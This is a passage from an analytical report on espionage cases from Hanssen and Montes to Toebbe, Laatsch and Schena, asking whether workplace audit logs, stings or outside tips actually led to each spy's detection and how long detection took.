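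Secrecy may hide other successes. The affidavits against Thompson and Lemma both state that they leave out some of what the agent knew. An agency might also conceal a log alert so that other insiders do not learn which behaviour triggers it. But it could announce that monitoring had caught a spy without describing the trigger, as the State Department more or less did, and the news would help to deter others and defend the agency's budget. If logs regularly provided the first evidence against spies, agencies would probably have announced at least a few more cases in the 15 years since President Obama's order.

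A larger number of successes could involve people who were never prosecuted. Suppose a technician opens three reports on a foreign war, an alert goes off the next morning, and the agency cancels the technician's clearance. The agency may never learn whether this was idle curiosity or the start of spying, and no court case would record the detection. The fastest detections are therefore the least likely to become public. Agencies could better show how often this happens, without revealing their methods, by publishing yearly counts of the espionage inquiries and cancelled clearances that began with a log alert or a records review.

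## Kevin Mallory and Jonathan Toebbe: quick arrests that began with a border search and a sting

The State Department found Lemma through its own records, but the FBI arrested Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, and Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, without any known help from an employer's audit trail. Mallory was in custody four months after a Chinese recruiter first contacted him, and Toebbe less than ten months after the FBI learned that he had offered submarine secrets to Brazil. Someone who looked only at these durations could mistake both arrests for evidence that monitoring has improved.

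### Mallory's four months

Mallory had worked for the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. His Top Secret clearance ended when he left government in October 2012. By early 2017 he was running a consultancy from home and had missed mortgage payments. That February a supposed recruiter contacted him on LinkedIn and introduced him to a man who called himself Michael Yang and claimed to work for a Chinese think tank. The appeals court described what followed in its opinion, *United States of America v. Kevin Patrick Mallory*, available on FindLaw.

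Mallory flew to Shanghai on 10 March and emailed Yang three unclassified documents, one with the CIA's seal, as examples of what he had. During Mallory's second trip, in April, Yang gave him a Samsung phone customised to send encrypted messages. A few days after returning home, Mallory paid a FedEx clerk in Virginia to scan nine documents onto a memory card and shred the paper. From 1 May he used the phone to send Yang two of the nine: a handwritten table of contents and a classified summary of a proposed operation against China.

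The table shows what investigators gained at each step.

| Date in 2017 | Step | What investigators gained |
|---|---|---|
| Between February and April | Mallory messaged former CIA colleagues | Reports to CIA security that named him |
| 21 April | Customs officers searched him in Chicago | $16,500 in undeclared cash, and a phone he called a present for his wife |
| 12 May | A CIA investigator interviewed him, as he had asked | His admission that the phone was for secret contact with people he took for Chinese intelligence officers |
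| 24 May | He demonstrated the phone to the FBI | A copy of its contents, and some messages he had expected to be gone |
| About 2 June | The FBI examined the copy | More messages, including one about blacking out a Top Secret marking |
| 22 June | Agents arrested him and searched his home | A hidden memory card holding the scanned documents |

A jury convicted Mallory in June 2018, and he received a 20-year prison sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*.

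### Who noticed Mallory first

Accounts differ on what prompted the investigation of Mallory. Prosecutors said it was the undeclared cash, Fox News (2017) reported. According to CBS News' *How a former CIA officer was caught betraying his country*, former colleagues had reported Mallory to CIA security before customs officers stopped him, after he asked them to put him in touch with people who had current intelligence on China.

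Defence filings date Mallory's first message to 22 February, before either trip, according to Kahn (2018), in *Accused Spy Kevin Mallory Goes to Trial*. Mallory told the FBI that he first got in touch in about March, according to FBI agent Green's (2017) affidavit supporting his arrest. Two former colleagues testified that they had reported his requests, but at least one of the messages they received may have come after the airport search. The prosecutor told jurors that the search had frightened Mallory into contacting the CIA to build a cover story, Courthouse News reported.

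Mallory's own messages support the earlier date. On 3 May he told Yang that it had been "dicey" when "they asked for me by name", apparently referring to the customs officers. If they did ask for him by name, somebody had probably flagged him before he landed. The message is not conclusive, because he was negotiating for more money at the time and had a reason to exaggerate the danger. Most likely, colleagues reported him, the report led to the search, and the search pushed him into approaching the CIA again.

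Either way, the authorities had noticed Mallory at least ten days before he sent his first known classified document on 1 May. Customs officers had let him leave with the phone once he corrected his declaration and paid duty on his purchases. Seizing it might have prevented the transmission, but nobody had yet shown that it was anything other than a present, and he had not yet scanned the classified papers. An agency can therefore lose secrets even when suspicion arises very early.

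### Messages that survived by accident

Suspicion of Mallory remained fairly mild until 24 May, when he came to a hotel in Virginia expecting to meet the CIA again and found FBI agents there as well. He agreed to show them how the phone worked, believing it deleted old messages. When he switched it to its secure mode, part of his conversation with Yang appeared on the screen, including an offer to bring "the remainder of the documents" to China in June. According to FindLaw, one of the agents later testified that they realised the situation was "very different" from what they had first thought.

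Kahn reported that an analyst who examined the phone for the FBI believed the messaging app had crashed and left an unintended record. Chinese intelligence had supplied the phone, which held the most important digital evidence in the case, and could prevent a repeat by fixing the app.

Mallory's approach to the government contributed more to his arrest than the airport search did. Customs officers had seen the phone but had no copy of its contents. His lawyer told the jury that Mallory was on trial only because "he knocked on the front door of the CIA", according to Courthouse News. The jury rejected the innocent explanation for the visit, but the lawyer was probably right about its effect. Without the visit, the FBI would have needed another way to get the phone, and Mallory planned to return to Shanghai within weeks.

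No employer could have caught Mallory through its logs in 2017, because he had no classified account to monitor. One of the papers he scanned came from a slide presentation he had given to his supervisors at the Defense Intelligence Agency, so he had presumably kept it since leaving government. If so, he had held classified papers at home unnoticed for at least four and a half years before the airport search. A log might have recorded him printing the presentation, but officers print their own presentations all the time, and the log would not have shown that he took this one home.

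### Toebbe's letter to Brazil

Toebbe worked on the reactors that power American submarines. On 1 April 2020 he mailed a foreign government a package containing Navy documents, a memory card and a letter offering to sell more. NZ Herald reported in March 2022 that the country was Brazil. Brazil was trying to build its own nuclear submarine, so he had reason to expect interest. Messages released in court suggested he thought selling to Russia or China would be morally worse.

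Brazilian officials passed the letter to the FBI's representative in their country, who had the package by 20 December 2020, 263 days after Toebbe posted it. FBI agent Van Tromp (2021), whose affidavit describes the investigation, gave no reason for the delay. For more than eight months, the Brazilians could have answered the letter and started buying from Toebbe, and nothing in the affidavit suggests that the Navy knew its documents were missing.

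The FBI then began a sting:

- **26 December 2020:** An undercover agent posing as a Brazilian official emailed the sender, who signed himself "Alice".
- **10 February 2021:** Toebbe replied. In the following weeks he refused to meet anyone and asked for $100,000 in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who is paying whom.
- **29–30 May:** The FBI arranged a signal at a Brazilian government building in Washington, which convinced him that he was dealing with Brazil.
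- **26 June:** Agents watched him leave a memory card at a dead drop (a hiding place where one person leaves something for another) in West Virginia. He had hidden it inside half a peanut butter sandwich. His wife, Diana, appeared to be acting as lookout.
- **31 July and 28 August:** He left two more cards, one in a sticking-plaster wrapper and one in a chewing-gum packet.
- **9 October:** The FBI arrested the couple.

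Toebbe wrote in March that he had to consider that he might not be writing to the person he hoped for. In July he noted that the payments so far were exactly what investigators would offer to trap him. Brazil's help with the signal seems to have outweighed these doubts, since he gave up his demand to choose the drop sites after seeing the signal.

The attribution period was at most 188 days, from 20 December to the first dead drop. The FBI may have identified Toebbe sooner, but its emails suggest otherwise. The package had a return address in Pittsburgh, and as late as 31 May Toebbe, who lived some 200 miles away in Annapolis, was correcting the undercover agent's assumption that Pittsburgh would be convenient for him. The agent could have been pretending not to know, but a simpler explanation is that the FBI still had few leads other than the envelope.

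Agents waited another 105 days after seeing Toebbe at the dead drop, but the delay did little harm because his later deliveries went to the FBI, along with letters in which he listed what he had and described how he got it. In the Lemma and Perez-Lugones cases, suspects allegedly went on taking or leaking secrets while agents watched. Toebbe was sentenced to more than 19 years and his wife to more than 21, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*.

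### Several years of a few pages at a time

In his July letter, Toebbe wrote that he had "slowly and carefully collected" the material over several years in the normal course of his job and had smuggled it past security checkpoints a few pages at a time. He said he no longer had access to classified data. He had divided the collection into 51 packages, all but the last containing 100 sheets, for a total of 5,001 to 5,100 sheets. If he took them out over four years of 250 working days each, he averaged about five sheets a day. Many sheets held four reduced pages, so the average number of pages per day was higher.

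Taking five sheets a day would not have triggered an alert for bulk copying. A rule comparing Toebbe's reading with his duties would probably have missed him too, because he took mainly what his work gave him a reason to open. He mentioned leaving out some sections of one document because he had "no plausible reason" to request them. He had also been trained in the warning signs of an insider threat, and he boasted of displaying none of them. The government renewed his Top Secret clearance on 25 March 2020, a week before he posted the package.

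How long he went undetected therefore depends heavily on the starting point. It was 263 days from when he posted the letter, but several years from when he smuggled out the first page. The longest possible figure is about eight years and two months, because he joined the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme in October 2012. The shortest is about three years and eight months, if "several" means at least three and he had finished collecting by the time he wrote to Brazil. A database that dated his spying from the offer would record 18 months from start to arrest, although he had probably begun stealing at least three times that long before his arrest.

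### How stings pull the averages down

Stings often make detection look fast because the offer is the first event investigators can date. If an offer goes straight to the FBI, or reaches it within days, almost no time can pass between the recorded start of the spying and the first suspicion, even though the theft may have happened years earlier.

Brian Orr, a civilian computer engineer, worked at an Air Force laboratory in New York State on the network that controls military satellites. According to Herbig, he lost his access in 2011, retired and took technical data with him. He later sold two thumb drives for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent who he believed was working for China. In 2014 he was sentenced to 37 months. The sting may have been short, but Orr had kept the data since 2011.

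Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy cryptologic technician, likewise dealt with FBI agents posing as Russians. They arrested him in December 2012, less than two months after he left them a thumb drive. No Russian service received it, so his case is weak evidence of how long he would have lasted as a working spy.

Stings can greatly lower the average time to arrest. Suppose ten established spies each last ten years before arrest, and the FBI also runs ten stings lasting six months each. The average is (10 × 10 + 10 × 0.5) / 20 = 5.25 years. If the FBI runs 30 stings instead of ten, the average falls to (10 × 10 + 30 × 0.5) / 40, or about 2.9 years, even though the established spies still last ten years each.

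A sting can end espionage that would otherwise have lasted for years. A person who offers secrets to an undercover agent might have found a real buyer the following month, and Toebbe could have written to a second country if Brazil had never answered. But the credit belongs to whoever intercepted the offer, and the arrest doesn't show how quickly the employer would have noticed that its documents had been taken.

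### Counting the stings

Herbig did not publish a count of stings. She reported that at least ten people who began spying after 1989 passed information in hotel or motel rooms, and she linked this to the FBI's improved technique of recording such meetings. The comparison with earlier groups is shaky evidence of a sharp increase in stings. She recorded no hotel rooms for those groups, yet she describes how FBI agents posing as Soviet officials offered to meet a man named Jeffries in a hotel in 1985.

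The people she classed as intercepted before passing anything are a better substitute. The table gives the share of each group that lasted less than a year, calculated from her figures, with intercepted people counted as lasting no time.

| Began spying | Under a year, everyone | Under a year, without the intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 20 of 68 (29%) | 14 of 62 (23%) |
| 1980–1989 | 39 of 74 (53%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
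| 1990–2015 | 33 of 67 (49%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The share of very short careers rose by 20 percentage points between the first group and the last, but by less than seven when people who were intercepted before passing anything are excluded. Those people therefore account for about two-thirds of the apparent improvement.

Intercepted people and targets of stings overlap, but not completely. Border guards or police can intercept somebody without an undercover agent. Jeffries told the agents he had already given the Soviets more than 40 pages, so at least one sting followed a real loss. Another 1985 sting targeted Edward Buchanan, an Air Force student who turned out to have no secrets to sell. Removing the intercepted people therefore leaves in some stings and takes out some other arrests.

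For later years, this report relies on a small tally of eight cases brought between 2012 and 2025 against people accused of spying, or trying to spy, for a foreign state or an armed group: Hoffman, Orr, Mallory, Thompson, the Toebbes, Lemma, Schena and Nathan Laatsch. Four of these cases (Hoffman, Orr, the Toebbes and Laatsch) were stings. The tally is far from complete. For instance, it omits Ron Hansen and Jerry Lee, two former intelligence officers who pleaded guilty in cases linked to China. The proportion of stings is therefore a rough guide at best, but it suggests that stings are common enough to affect any average of recent cases.

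Without the four stings, most of the remaining cases are still short. Thompson was arrested 59 days after her reading changed, Mallory 104 days after he set off on his first trip to Shanghai, and Schena within about five months of the first photographs he is known to have taken. Lemma's case lasted longer, at 20 months or more. The Toebbe sting took 18 months from the offer, longer than three of these four cases. Stings therefore cannot account for all the short durations in recent cases, and truncation is another likely reason.

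### Whether the stings began with a digital lead

Defenders of monitoring could reply that logs may prompt a sting. For example, an alert might show an engineer copying files unrelated to his job. If that evidence were too weak for an arrest, the FBI might send an undercover agent to see whether he would sell them. The audit trail would then deserve the credit for the detection, even if the court papers mostly described the sting.

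The argument is reasonable, but the Toebbe case does not support it. The lead was a paper letter that Brazil handed over. The digital evidence came later, from Toebbe's own memory cards. They contained traces of the same version of a Macintosh operating system, which linked the April 2020 package to the later deliveries. Van Tromp connected Toebbe to the documents through his job history, stating that he would have had access to them in one or both of his assignments. Van Tromp cited no log entries, whereas the affidavits against Winner and Teixeira cited entries for the particular documents they had opened.

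Better records might still have shortened the 188 days. From December 2020 the Navy had copies of the stolen documents and could have looked for everyone who had printed them. Investigators in the Winner case had to search only 25 days of records, but Toebbe could have printed his copies at any time in the previous eight years. The Navy's search would have worked only if it had logged printing throughout those years and kept the logs.

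The other known leads were not log alerts either. The FBI noticed Jeffries when he visited the Soviet Military Office, and a tip led it to Laatsch. The published accounts do not establish what first drew attention to Orr and Hoffman, so a digital lead remains possible. Herbig also counted the detection methods mentioned in public sources. Surveillance and tips made up 58% of the methods mentioned for the last group. Computer monitoring falls into a miscellaneous category with police searches, polygraph results and several other methods, and that category's share fell from 23% in the first group to 17% in the last. Herbig warned that public accounts of detection can be vague or even doctored, so these figures could miss some cases that logs helped detect, but they show no sign that logs contributed more over time.

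A digital lead would have been most useful in Orr's case. He knew he was about to lose his access and set material aside to sell later. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at the defence company Lockheed, did much the same when he retired in 1989, and later offered his papers to undercover agents on five occasions for $100,000. Employers can find out who is about to leave and check what they have recently copied or printed. Such a check on Orr could have come before he had a buyer, real or pretended.

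## Spies who lasted into the era of networked computers

Employers' logs played no known part in the arrests of Mallory and Toebbe. The FBI, however, had logs that could have exposed Robert Hanssen, one of its counterintelligence agents, well before his arrest in February 2001, but nobody read them. Hanssen was one of several people who began spying for Moscow or Havana when American agencies kept their secrets on paper and were still free after those agencies had moved them onto computer networks.

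### Hanssen and the FBI's case system

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes three periods in which Hanssen spied: November 1979 to spring 1981, October 1985 to December 1991, and July 1999 until his arrest. He was therefore active for a little over nine of the 21 years. For most of the other 12, there was no theft for a log to record, although he tried to resume contact with the Russians in 1993.

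Hanssen relied heavily on a network only in his last period of spying. In 1995 the FBI launched Automated Case Support, a database of its investigative files, and that year it posted Hanssen to the State Department, where he had a computer connected to the system. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, later reviewed his searches. According to its report, *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), he searched for his own name in several spellings, his home address, the code names of espionage investigations and the names of agents who worked on them. He also checked whether the FBI had assigned anyone to watch his dead drops.

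The system logged all of this. After the arrest, FBI staff used the logs to identify thousands of files that he had downloaded or displayed for long enough to read or print. Justice Department rules required the system to have an audit function, but the FBI reviewed the logs only if somebody had already alleged wrongdoing. No allegation led to such a review before his arrest, so nobody read the records of searches that might have aroused suspicion. Some FBI systems also lacked the resources for required audits.

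The system did have one kind of alert, a "silent hit" message sent to the agent in charge when an employee without permission searched for certain restricted cases. Hanssen mostly avoided triggering it because he had broad access as a headquarters supervisor and because colleagues had failed to restrict about 500 of the documents he opened.

In spring 1999, Hanssen came across the FBI's most important Russian espionage investigation in the bureau's database. The FBI was searching for him, but it had focused on an innocent CIA officer, whose name Hanssen worked out within a day. He also learned from the file that agents had removed surveillance devices from the officer's home, and he concluded that the FBI might start looking elsewhere.

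The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have marked Hanssen as someone worth investigating. That conclusion is persuasive even allowing for hindsight, because few honest employees would repeatedly search an espionage database for their own address. If 25,000 people used the system and 1% of them looked themselves up once a year out of curiosity, that would produce 250 alerts a year, or about one per working day, which a single reviewer could handle. His searches for drop sites were even more incriminating, but the FBI could not have written a rule to catch them without knowing where the sites were.

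At best, a review could have caught Hanssen soon after 1995, almost six years before his arrest. That would have prevented his entire third period of spying, but not the second, when he betrayed sources whom the Soviets executed.

### Fourteen years without the right suspect

In late 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had arrested two of its best sources, the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. The inspector general treated this as the first notice of losses attributable to Hanssen. If that date is the dividing line, his spying went undetected for about seven years and took about another 14 to attribute to him. The division is rough because Aldrich Ames had betrayed the same two men a few months before Hanssen did, and his betrayal alone could account for their arrest.

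An FBI task force tried to establish who in the bureau had read the two men's files, but couldn't because the bureau tracked its documents so poorly. In September 1987 it nevertheless reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. A reliable access log would have given the task force a list of names to investigate, probably including Hanssen, who had worked in the unit that analysed Soviet operations. The list might have been long, since a joint CIA and FBI team that later examined the losses counted 40 CIA employees with access to the compromised operations.

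In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in the Hanssen home, and the supervisor did nothing. FBI computer specialists later found a password-breaking program on Hanssen's machine. He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and he faced no consequences. The discovery had reached the right office, so better software would not have helped unless the people receiving its alerts were also more sceptical.

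The FBI began investigating Hanssen himself because of material from the KGB's file on him, which it obtained through a Russian source in late 2000. It arrested him about three months after opening the inquiry. Hanssen told debriefers that he would not have spied if he had thought detection likely, but he named detailed financial disclosure as the strongest deterrent, ahead of computer audits. As a convicted spy, he had reasons to blame his employer, though his constant checking of the case system suggests that he did think about the risk of being caught.

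The FBI was slow to fix the problem. In 2002 it listed stronger computer audits among its interim reforms. A year later the inspector general found that these audits depended on individual case agents and looked only at past activity, so agents were not alerted immediately when someone tried to open their files without authorisation. A follow-up in 2007 found that security had improved but the work was unfinished, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007).

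### Montes: a spy who stayed within her job

Ana Montes agreed to help Cuban intelligence in December 1984 and joined the Defense Intelligence Agency the following September. She became its leading analyst on Cuba, with access to Top Secret intelligence and several specially restricted programmes. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, 16 years and nine months after she agreed to spy.

Unlike Hanssen, who ignored the possibility of an audit, Montes took precautions against one. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken* (2005), she believed the agency could trace its employees' computer use. She therefore searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her work, and said she never downloaded classified files. CNN (2016) reported that she memorised what she read and typed it up at home.

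The inspector general thought the agency's warnings about monitoring may have deterred her from downloading. If so, the warnings reduced how much Cuba received but did not stop her spying, and they left investigators without the evidence that downloading would have created. A check for reading outside her duties would have found nothing, because her job was to work on Cuba.

A colleague came closer to exposing Ana Montes than any computer did. In April 1996 he reported that her conduct surrounding Cuba's downing of two civilian aircraft seemed odd. Scott Carmichael, an agency investigator, interviewed her that November and suspected she was hiding something, but could not substantiate the colleague's concerns.

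By then the government may already have known that Cuba had a spy. Cuban defectors had reported one in the Defense Department, and Spyscape's *The Queen of Cuba, Part 2* dates their tip to 1994. By April 1998 investigators were looking for someone who had travelled to the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay at a particular time. They believed this person probably worked for the CIA. They looked for flight records, but the military's air transport command routinely destroyed them after six months.

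In September 2000 Carmichael heard about the search. He checked a list of his agency's visitors to Guantanamo on the relevant dates and recognised Montes's name. The FBI also knew that the spy had bought a particular model of computer in Alexandria, Virginia, in 1996, and an agent found the shop's record of the sale to Montes.

Her undetected period therefore lasted between nine and 13 years, and her attribution period between two and a half and six. Two stored records, a visitor list and a sales record, identified her, but only after investigators had learned from foreign intelligence what to look for. If somebody had checked the visitor list in April 1998, the search might have ended more than two years sooner. The main obstacle was that the agencies did not share what they knew, which the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General blamed on indifferent management and rivalry between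 the agencies.

### The Myerses: a faint trace on a hard drive

Kendall Myers, a State Department instructor and later an intelligence analyst, visited Cuba in December 1978, according to the Justice Department. He and his future wife, Gwendolyn, agreed to work for Cuban intelligence the following year. The FBI arrested them about 30 years later, in June 2009.

Kendall Myers received a Top Secret clearance in 1985. From July 2001 to October 2007 he worked full time on Europe in the Bureau of Intelligence and Research, where he used classified databases daily. Gwendolyn Myers worked for a bank and never held a clearance, as the Justice Department noted when it announced the arrests, so no government log could have recorded her.

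*Spies Like Them* (Diaz, 2009) quotes the FBI's affidavit on what investigators found on his work computer. Between 22 August 2006 and his retirement on 31 October 2007, he viewed more than 200 intelligence reports on Cuba, more than 75 of which had nothing substantial about the countries he covered. That is just over three Cuba reports a week, of which only about one had no clear connection to his job.

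A 2023 review found Abraham Lemma, who worked in the same bureau as Myers 15 years later. Lemma's pattern was much clearer, because a help-desk technician had no reason to open any of the reports he copied. An analyst of Europe like Myers might read about Cuba because a European government traded with it, or because he was curious. A weekly alert on Myers would have been easy to dismiss, but a reviewer who looked at the whole 14 months might have asked why one small country outside his region kept coming up.

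The government has not said publicly what first drew its attention to the couple. A supervisor confronted Kendall Myers after a trip to China in 2006, which worried the couple, according to RANE's *Cuba* (2009). This suggests only that a colleague may have tipped off investigators. In April 2009 an undercover FBI agent posing as a Cuban officer approached Myers, and the couple talked freely about their past. They described trips to six countries between 2002 and 2005 to meet their Cuban contacts, and the FBI confirmed all of the trips from official records. The known records supported the prosecution, but there is no sign that a routine review of them led to the investigation.

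### Rocha: two decades after leaving

Victor Manuel Rocha joined the State Department in 1981 and rose to be ambassador to Bolivia. He served on the White House's National Security Council staff in the 1990s, which gave him access to American policy on Cuba. He left the department in 2002 and later advised the military command responsible for Latin America until about 2012. The FBI arrested him in December 2023, and he pleaded guilty the next year to acting as a Cuban agent. Prosecutors said he began serving Cuba in 1981, about 42 years before his arrest.

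The FBI had received information that Rocha was a Cuban agent before one of its undercover agents contacted him in November 2022, but it has not named the source. Over three meetings, Rocha boasted of having worked for Cuba for decades. The Associated Press later reported that a former CIA officer had passed on a Cuban defector's warning about him in 2006, and that the CIA did not believe it. If that account is right, the attribution period was at least 16 years.

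Computer records played no part in the public case. The charges did not depend on the theft of any particular document, so it is hard to say what an audit could have found. An ambassador can also help a foreign government by describing a conversation or arguing for a policy, which may leave no unusual entry in a log.

### Delisle and Kia: long careers that began after 2005

These careers all began during the Cold War, but two cases outside the United States suggest that long spying careers are not just a remnant of it.

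Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in July 2007 and offered to sell secrets. He worked at an intelligence centre in Halifax, where he could read material from Canada and its closest allies. Roughly once a month he searched for reports that would interest Russia, carried copies home on a memory stick and left them in an email account he shared with Russian intelligence. Police arrested him in January 2012, after four and a half years, and he received a 20-year sentence.

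Monthly deliveries over that period would mean he moved secrets to removable media about 50 times. A working alert for such copying would have had many chances to detect him. According to Canadian press reports, though, the investigation began when American officials warned Canada's security intelligence service, which watched him for months before the police became involved.

Peyman Kia worked for Sweden's security service, Säpo, and for its military intelligence service. In January 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for spying for Russian military intelligence from September 2011 to September 2021, with his brother's help. Kia denied the charges. He had left intelligence work by about 2015 and was at the Swedish Food Agency when he was arrested. Säpo had reportedly been looking for a mole since 2017. If so, the spying went undetected for between five and six years, and identifying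 him took up to four more. Much of the trial took place in secret, so it is unclear what prompted the search or how much access logs helped.

### Years that workplace logs could not shorten

The table separates the time each person had access to secrets from the time afterwards. Dates under "Access ended" are approximate where the public record is vague.

| Person | Spying began | Access ended | Arrest | Start to arrest | Time after access ended | Known or reported trigger |
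|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen | November 1979 | At arrest | February 2001 | 21 years | None | Russian source |
| Montes | December 1984 | At arrest | September 2001 | 17 years | None | Cuban defectors |
| Kendall Myers | 1979 | October 2007 | June 2009 | 30 years | 19 months | Not disclosed |
| Rocha | 1981 | 2002, or 2012 at the latest | December 2023 | 42 years | 11 to 21 years | Undisclosed source |
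| Delisle | July 2007 | At arrest | January 2012 | 4½ years | None | Warning from American officials |
| Kia | September 2011 | About 2015 | September 2021 | 10 years | About 6 years | Not disclosed |

Rocha's 42 years overstate the failure of monitoring, because for at least 11 of them he probably had no government account to monitor. Counting only the years with access, Kia's ten become about four. Even the years with access overstate how long logs could have revealed spying. Hanssen was inactive for more than half of his, and much of what he, Montes and Rocha read in the 1980s was on paper.

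Old logs can help investigators after a spy leaves if somebody has kept them. In the Myers case, the count of Cuba reports covers only the last 14 months of a 30-year career, perhaps because of the hard drive's age, but it shows how little evidence may remain. To check what Rocha read in the 1990s, the State Department would have needed records that were nearly 30 years old when the FBI approached him.

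### Whether current monitoring would have caught them

Defenders of audit trails can point out that the American monitoring requirement dates from October 2011. By then Hanssen and Montes were in prison, Kendall Myers had been retired for four years, and Rocha was near the end of his advisory work. Their careers show what agencies missed when they barely reviewed logs, but provide little evidence about systems designed to raise alerts.

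Hanssen's searches were so strange that even a basic review should have caught him, so his case supports reading the logs. It is less clear that a review would have caught Myers, whose reading was only slightly out of place. Delisle copied files to removable media, which current tools are meant to detect. He was in custody three months after the 2011 American order on insider threats, which did not apply to Canada. His case shows that a long spying career could begin well after the Cold War, but not that modern monitoring would have missed it.

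The defence doesn't account for Montes's case, even though it is one of the oldest. She assumed that the agency was watching and avoided doing anything that would look unusual. An agency with every tool the 2011 order requires could still have missed an analyst who read only what her job required and memorized it. The defence may also fail to account for Rocha's case, for a similar reason, but too little is public about what he passed on to be sure.

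Kia's case most directly challenges the idea that audit trails speed detection, since he began spying just as the American requirement was being introduced and worked for a service whose job included catching spies. But Sweden was not bound by that requirement either, and no public account describes how closely Säpo reviewed its logs. His case is good evidence that a spy could last for years on modern networks, but little can be inferred from it about how well a fully monitored network catches spies.

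There is no comparable known American case of someone who started after 2011 and lasted ten years. That is mildly encouraging, but less so because spies who have not yet been caught are missing from the record.

A foreign source or an ally exposed these long-serving spies in the cases where the trigger is known. Such sources appear unpredictably, so even an unreliable log review could make a large difference. Suppose that defectors and allies expose each active spy at a rate of 0.05 a year, which gives an average career of 1/0.05 = 20 years. If log reviews independently caught spies at a rate of 0.15 a year, the combined rate would be 0.2 and the average would fall to five years. For someone like Montes, whose reading gave reviewers nothing to find, the log-review rate might be close to zero and the average would stay near 20 years.

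## Notes, memory and photographs: what system records miss

Ana Montes left reviewers little to find because the material she read suited her job and she memorised it. Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, where his work included setting up the monitoring of other employees. Logs could show which secret reports he opened, but not that he copied them by hand onto notepaper and took the pages home.

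### An offer by email

In March 2025 Laatsch emailed a friendly foreign government, offering finished intelligence reports and some unprocessed intelligence. He claimed "intimate knowledge of how DIA tracks and monitors user activity", according to Law&Crime's *Intelligence worker unhappy with Trump admin tried to share classified info*. The FBI received a tip about the offer and began an operation that month, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. Press reports name the country as Germany, and ClearanceJobs reported that the email's recipient had alerted the United States.

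To show that he was genuine, Laatsch attached pictures of two government identity cards with his name and photograph blacked out. Other details on one card identified him, according to court records quoted in ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. Anderson (2025) reported in *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made* that records from outside email accounts also pointed to him. An undercover agent posing as an official of the foreign government then wrote to him.

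Laatsch's undetected period, measured from his email, was at most 30 days. The FBI had identified him before he began copying for the undercover agent on 28 April, so the attribution period was at most 58 days. As far as the public account shows, neither his detection nor his identification depended on his employer's records. Brazil took 263 days to pass on Jonathan Toebbe's letter, so much of the difference between the two cases comes from how quickly the foreign government acted. A less friendly government might have accepted Laatsch's offer, and his agency would then have had to find him by itself.

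### What the cameras recorded

Laatsch copied reports by hand at his desk on 28, 29 and 30 April and left a thumb drive in a park in Arlington, Virginia, on 1 May. It held nine documents he had typed from his notes, eight of which contained information marked Top Secret, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. He told the agent that many of them had taken 40 to 60 minutes each. At that pace, all nine would have taken six to nine hours, or two to three hours a day.

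Government Executive's *Intelligence agency employee arrested for trying to share classified info* (2025) reported that video from inside the agency showed him copying from 28 April, and again between 16 and 27 May, while he was logged in to his workstation. ALXnow dates the footage from 15 April, but 28 April fits better with a first delivery on 1 May. He folded the pages and hid them in his clothing and lunchbox. Mallin's *Intelligence agency IT specialist charged with attempting to provide classified information* (2025) reported that another employee saw him put pages in the lunchbox. It is unclear whether that employee already knew about the investigation.

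On 10 May, 12 days after cameras first recorded him copying, Laatsch told the undercover agent that his employer could not easily open a case on him without his noticing. On 29 May he went to another park, transferred more than 20 documents from a laptop and was arrested. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026. The defence agreed to recommend at least 11 years in prison, and prosecutors agreed to recommend no more than 18. The court is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027.

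The cameras recorded the copying but did not expose him. ClearanceJobs noted that they might have been there already or been installed for the investigation. All the copying described publicly took place after the FBI knew who he was, so it doesn't fairly test whether the agency's software could have raised the first alarm, and the case is poor evidence that monitoring failed. It is better evidence of what a log leaves out, since investigators needed the video to show what he was doing at a workstation he was allowed to use.

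### Access and removal

Access records show that an account opened a document, while removal records show that its contents went somewhere else, such as a personal email account or a removable drive. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Criminal Complaint* (Meredith, 2025) describes how Michael Schena of the State Department left both kinds of record within ten days.

On 17 February 2025 Schena downloaded a document marked sensitive but unclassified and emailed it to his personal account. The system warned him that this might violate department policy, but he sent it anyway. The email records the removal, including what he sent, when and to which address. On 27 February he opened at least five Secret documents on a classified network and photographed his screen with a phone. Log entries for those documents would look the same if he had only read them. The evidence that he had photographed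 them came from a camera, and agents stopped him outside his home while he still had the phone.

They were probably watching him already, since they stopped him so soon afterwards. The email warning may have drawn their attention, but Meredith did not explain how the investigation began. The affidavit also shows that Schena began passing on information earlier than his photographs suggest. In June 2022 he sent an online contact the text of a sensitive but unclassified document and received $500 two days later. They stopped him two years and eight months after he sent that text, and about five months after his first known photographs of secret documents.

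A record of access can help raise an alert only if the reading looks unusual for the person's job. Schena was a desk officer for the southern Caribbean, and the five documents concerned American diplomatic relations, so opening them may well have looked routine. Kendall Myers's reading on Cuba was only slightly outside his job, and Montes's was within hers.

Laatsch might have been easier to spot. As a monitoring specialist, he had less obvious need for finished intelligence reports than an analyst would, and he copied nine in three days. By comparison, Abraham Lemma, whose reading was unrelated to his help-desk work, opened or copied fewer than six a week. Comparing Laatsch's reading with his duties could have produced a justified alert, although a reviewer would first have had to rule out that he was testing a system or helping with an inquiry.

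More intensive monitoring still does not reliably show whether an employee who opened a document also took its contents out. Screenshots could show that a two-page report stayed on Laatsch's screen for 50 minutes, but an employee who opened the same report and then went to a meeting would leave a similar record.

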